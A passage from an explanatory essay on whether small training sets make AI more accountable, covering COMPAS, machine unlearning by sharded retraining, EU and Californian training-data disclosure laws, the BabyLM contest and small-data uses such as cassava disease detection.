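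A small and public training set would not have helped Rodríguez. The mistake was in his own file, and he needed the formula to find out what difference it had made to his score. He also needed someone with the authority and the duty to recalculate it.

The secret COMPAS formula was about as accurate as a much simpler one. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend in about 65% of roughly 7,000 cases in Florida, while a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was right in about 67%. Neither formula is accurate enough to decide whether a person goes free, but a defendant can at least contest the simple one because anyone can check it by hand.

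Some courts have begun to require explanations of automated decisions, whatever the size of the training set. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. Using a small training set would not by itself satisfy this requirement.

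A smaller set is more useful when the fault lies in the model. Developers may not be able to tell which examples caused the fault by reading them, but when each training run takes minutes, they can test many guesses by retraining and then publish what they changed.

Small sets also cause errors, especially for minorities. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers belong to an ethnic group, and the bank wants to know how often its model wrongly rejects them. A test on 1,000 customers would include about 20 members of the group, so if the true rate is 20%, the estimate could easily be off by 18 percentage points. With 100,000 customers, the margin falls to about two points. A bank that collects very little data may be unable to tell whether it is discriminating.

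### Deleting data by retraining

To be certain of removing an example's influence from a neural network, a developer has to delete the example from the training set and retrain the network from scratch. Whether this is practical depends on how much computation retraining takes.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Training text | 133 million tokens, ten passes | 15 trillion tokens, one pass |
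| Operations | 8 × 10^17 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Time on one processor | 2.2 hours | 228 years |

The times assume that each processor performs 10^14 operations a second, which a modern data-centre processor can sustain. The developer of the small model could retrain it every night and honour all the day's erasure requests. The developer of the large model would need more than eight days for each run, even with 10,000 processors. EU law normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request to erase personal data. The large developer could therefore, in theory, combine a month's requests, but it would pay for a complete training run every month.

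In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain only part of a system. The developer divides the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, one deletion takes a twentieth of the work of retraining the whole system.

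The developer also divides each shard into slices, trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves a copy after each stage. To delete an example from the last slice, the developer returns to the copy saved just before that slice was added and repeats only the final stage. Deleting an example from the first slice means retraining the shard's model from the start. Averaged over all positions of the deleted example, slicing saves at most a third of the work of retraining on a shard.

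The savings shrink quickly as more people make requests, because the requests fall in different shards. Fifty requests spread at random over 20 shards would affect about 18 of them. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, which handled requests in batches, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

Sharding also makes each model worse, because each one learns from less data. The next table applies the corrected loss formula to a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters), with 1.37 trillion tokens divided among the shards.

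| Shards | Work for one deletion | Work for 50 deletions | Loss of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.97 |
| 10 | 10% | 99% | 2.07 |
| 20 | 5% | 92% | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1% | 39% | 2.30 |

With ten shards, each of these models would predict text less well than an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's computing budget. Combining their predictions would recover some of the loss, but the developer would have to run ten large models for every answer. Sharding suits small classifiers much better than chatbots.

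Developers can instead adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted information, which takes far less computation. But the information may still be in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) by storing the parameters of treated models with less precision, a routine way to save memory. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after their parameters were rounded to four bits.

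In 2023, Hugging Face recommended that people ask developers to remove data from current and future versions of the training set. People benefit from the removal when the developer trains its next model, but they have to know that the data are in the set before they can ask.

Cheap retraining also makes it easier for regulators to order a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. A regulator may well hesitate to order the same for a model that was very expensive to train and that millions of people use, but it would have less reason to hesitate if the developer could quickly replace the model.

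These benefits largely disappear when the small set is used for fine-tuning. A hospital that adapts a commercial language model with 5,000 of its own letters can delete one letter and repeat the fine-tuning cheaply, but it can do nothing about a patient's records that the developer collected from the web.

### Naming who answers

A developer can name the people responsible for a model whatever data it was trained on. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a commitment to do this for the models that could cause the most widespread harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people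 in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power.

Small data can make responsibility less clear if it leads more organisations to fine-tune somebody else's model. If the hospital's system gives dangerous advice, the hospital may blame the original developer, and the developer may blame the 5,000 letters used for fine-tuning. Californian law partly addresses this by counting anyone who substantially modifies a public AI system as a developer, with the same duty to describe the training data. An injured patient can then question both parties, but this duty does not establish which of them was at fault.

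### What the law requires in December 2026

Only one of the three main laws on training data in Europe and California can restrict how much data a developer uses, and it sets no numerical limit.

| Law | Requirement | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c) | Use personal data only as far as the purpose requires | Depends on necessity; personal data only |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | None |
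| California's AB 2013 | Publish documentation on 12 topics | None |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. Lawyers call this data minimisation. A developer whose model would work equally well without people's home addresses should leave them out, but one that can show it needs ten million medical scans may be allowed to use them. The requirement that data be "adequate" also means that a set can be too small for its purpose.

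Regulators have not interpreted the rule as a ban on large training sets. The CNIL, the French data-protection authority, said in its 2025 recommendations that minimisation does not prevent developers from using them, as long as they select and clean the data to avoid unnecessary personal information. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked them to consider how much personal data a developer processes and whether it could achieve the same purpose with less. A developer can often comply by removing names or blurring faces, which leaves the number of documents or pictures unchanged. The rule does not apply to text that contains no personal data.

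Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act instead requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Developers must use the Commission's form, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

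The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has developers report the overall amount of training data only in broad ranges. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so two sets in the middle range can differ in size by up to a factor of 10,000. Developers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. For large companies this means the top 10% of domains, so the owner of a small blog will probably not find it on the list.

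The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The office can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

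A requirement to use small training sets could put developers outside this law's scope. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The small model in the retraining example took 8 × 10^17, about 125,000 times fewer, so its developer would not have to publish a summary.

The AI Act has separate rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. The training data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, so a company may have to collect more data about some groups. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

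California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics that developers must document on their websites, such as the owners or sources of the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Developers must give the number of data points, but a general range is enough.

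The resulting documents can be very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partner data, user data and synthetic data. An illustrator could not learn from the disclosure whether OpenAI had used one of her drawings. AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

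xAI, which is suing to block the law, argues not only that it exposes trade secrets but also that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. California replies that the law asks only for factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in support of the law, which argues that users need this information to make informed choices. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

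### What small training sets cost in ability

The BabyLM Challenge gives a good idea of what a language model can learn from a set that a person could read. It is a yearly contest to train models on about as much language as a child encounters. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) put that amount at under 100 million words, and estimate that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The two main tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words. Contestants may train on the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

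In the contest's first round, held in 2023, the winning models did better on the contest's own tests than models trained on trillions of words. But many of these tests concern grammar. BLiMP, for example, presents pairs of sentences such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. The winning models also had an architecture designed to fill gaps in a text, which is useful for classifying sentences but not for holding a conversation.

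Knowledge is harder to fit into 100 million words. English Wikipedia alone has more than four billion, so the training set could include at most about 2.5% of it, with no room left for law, medicine or computer code. The loss formula gives even a model of unlimited size a loss of about 4.0 after one pass through 133 million tokens, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. A loss of 4.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 56 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla's to choosing among about seven. If four passes help nearly as much as four times the data, the loss falls from 4.0 to about 3.2, or 23 tokens. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to training sets of about 5 billion tokens or more.

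Chinchilla itself is far behind the models of 2026. Mozilla reports that the best closed models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open-weight models reach the same level about four months later. No BabyLM model comes close. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the contest is still useful to developers of large models, because methods that help a model learn more from 100 million words might also reduce the cost of training on much larger sets. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese.

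Many narrow tasks need far less data. The two-factor formula for reoffending required only a few thousand records, and most of Oates and Jensen's decision trees stopped gaining accuracy before they had used all the examples. In 2017 Amanda Ramcharan and colleagues trained a network to recognise diseases of cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa, with 2,756 photographs taken in Tanzania. It correctly classified about 93% of photographs not used in training. Farmers in East Africa now use a small model offline on their phones for the same purpose.

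The cassava network, however, had already learned to recognise shapes and textures from more than a million ImageNet photographs. Husanjot Chahal and Helen Toner of Georgetown University found this technique, called transfer learning, especially promising in a report on small data. In AI: Decoded's *The power of small data*, they cite a German team that improved its speech recognition by first training the model on a larger set of English recordings. Such projects need little new data, but someone still has to be accountable for the large set they depend on.

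### The best case for small data

The advocates' best argument is about who has power over a system, and it does not depend on the claim that large data sets create black boxes. When a community collects its own recordings for a purpose it has chosen, its members know who holds the data, can object to a new use, and can insist that the developer remove recordings and retrain the system. Chahal adds that small-data methods reduce the incentive to collect personal information, so less of it may be exposed to leaks.

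Smaller training sets also help accountability by making training cheap enough for outsiders to check a developer's claims. If training takes two hours on one processor, a court's expert could repeat the run from the published data and training record and see whether the result matches the model in use. The expert could then retrain without the disputed examples and measure what changes. Olmo's developers publish everything needed for the same test, but few universities could afford to repeat a run on 6 trillion tokens.

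For a credit score, a crop diagnosis or a speech recogniser for one language, an agency could reasonably ask a supplier to show why it needs more than a small, documented set of data used with people's consent. It should also ask for a readable model where one is accurate enough, since COMPAS had little data and still left Rodríguez without an explanation. Requiring such a small training set would rule out any useful general chatbot. For chatbots, an agency would get more accountability from open data, searchable indexes and a named person with the power to correct decisions, all of which are possible even with trillions of tokens.
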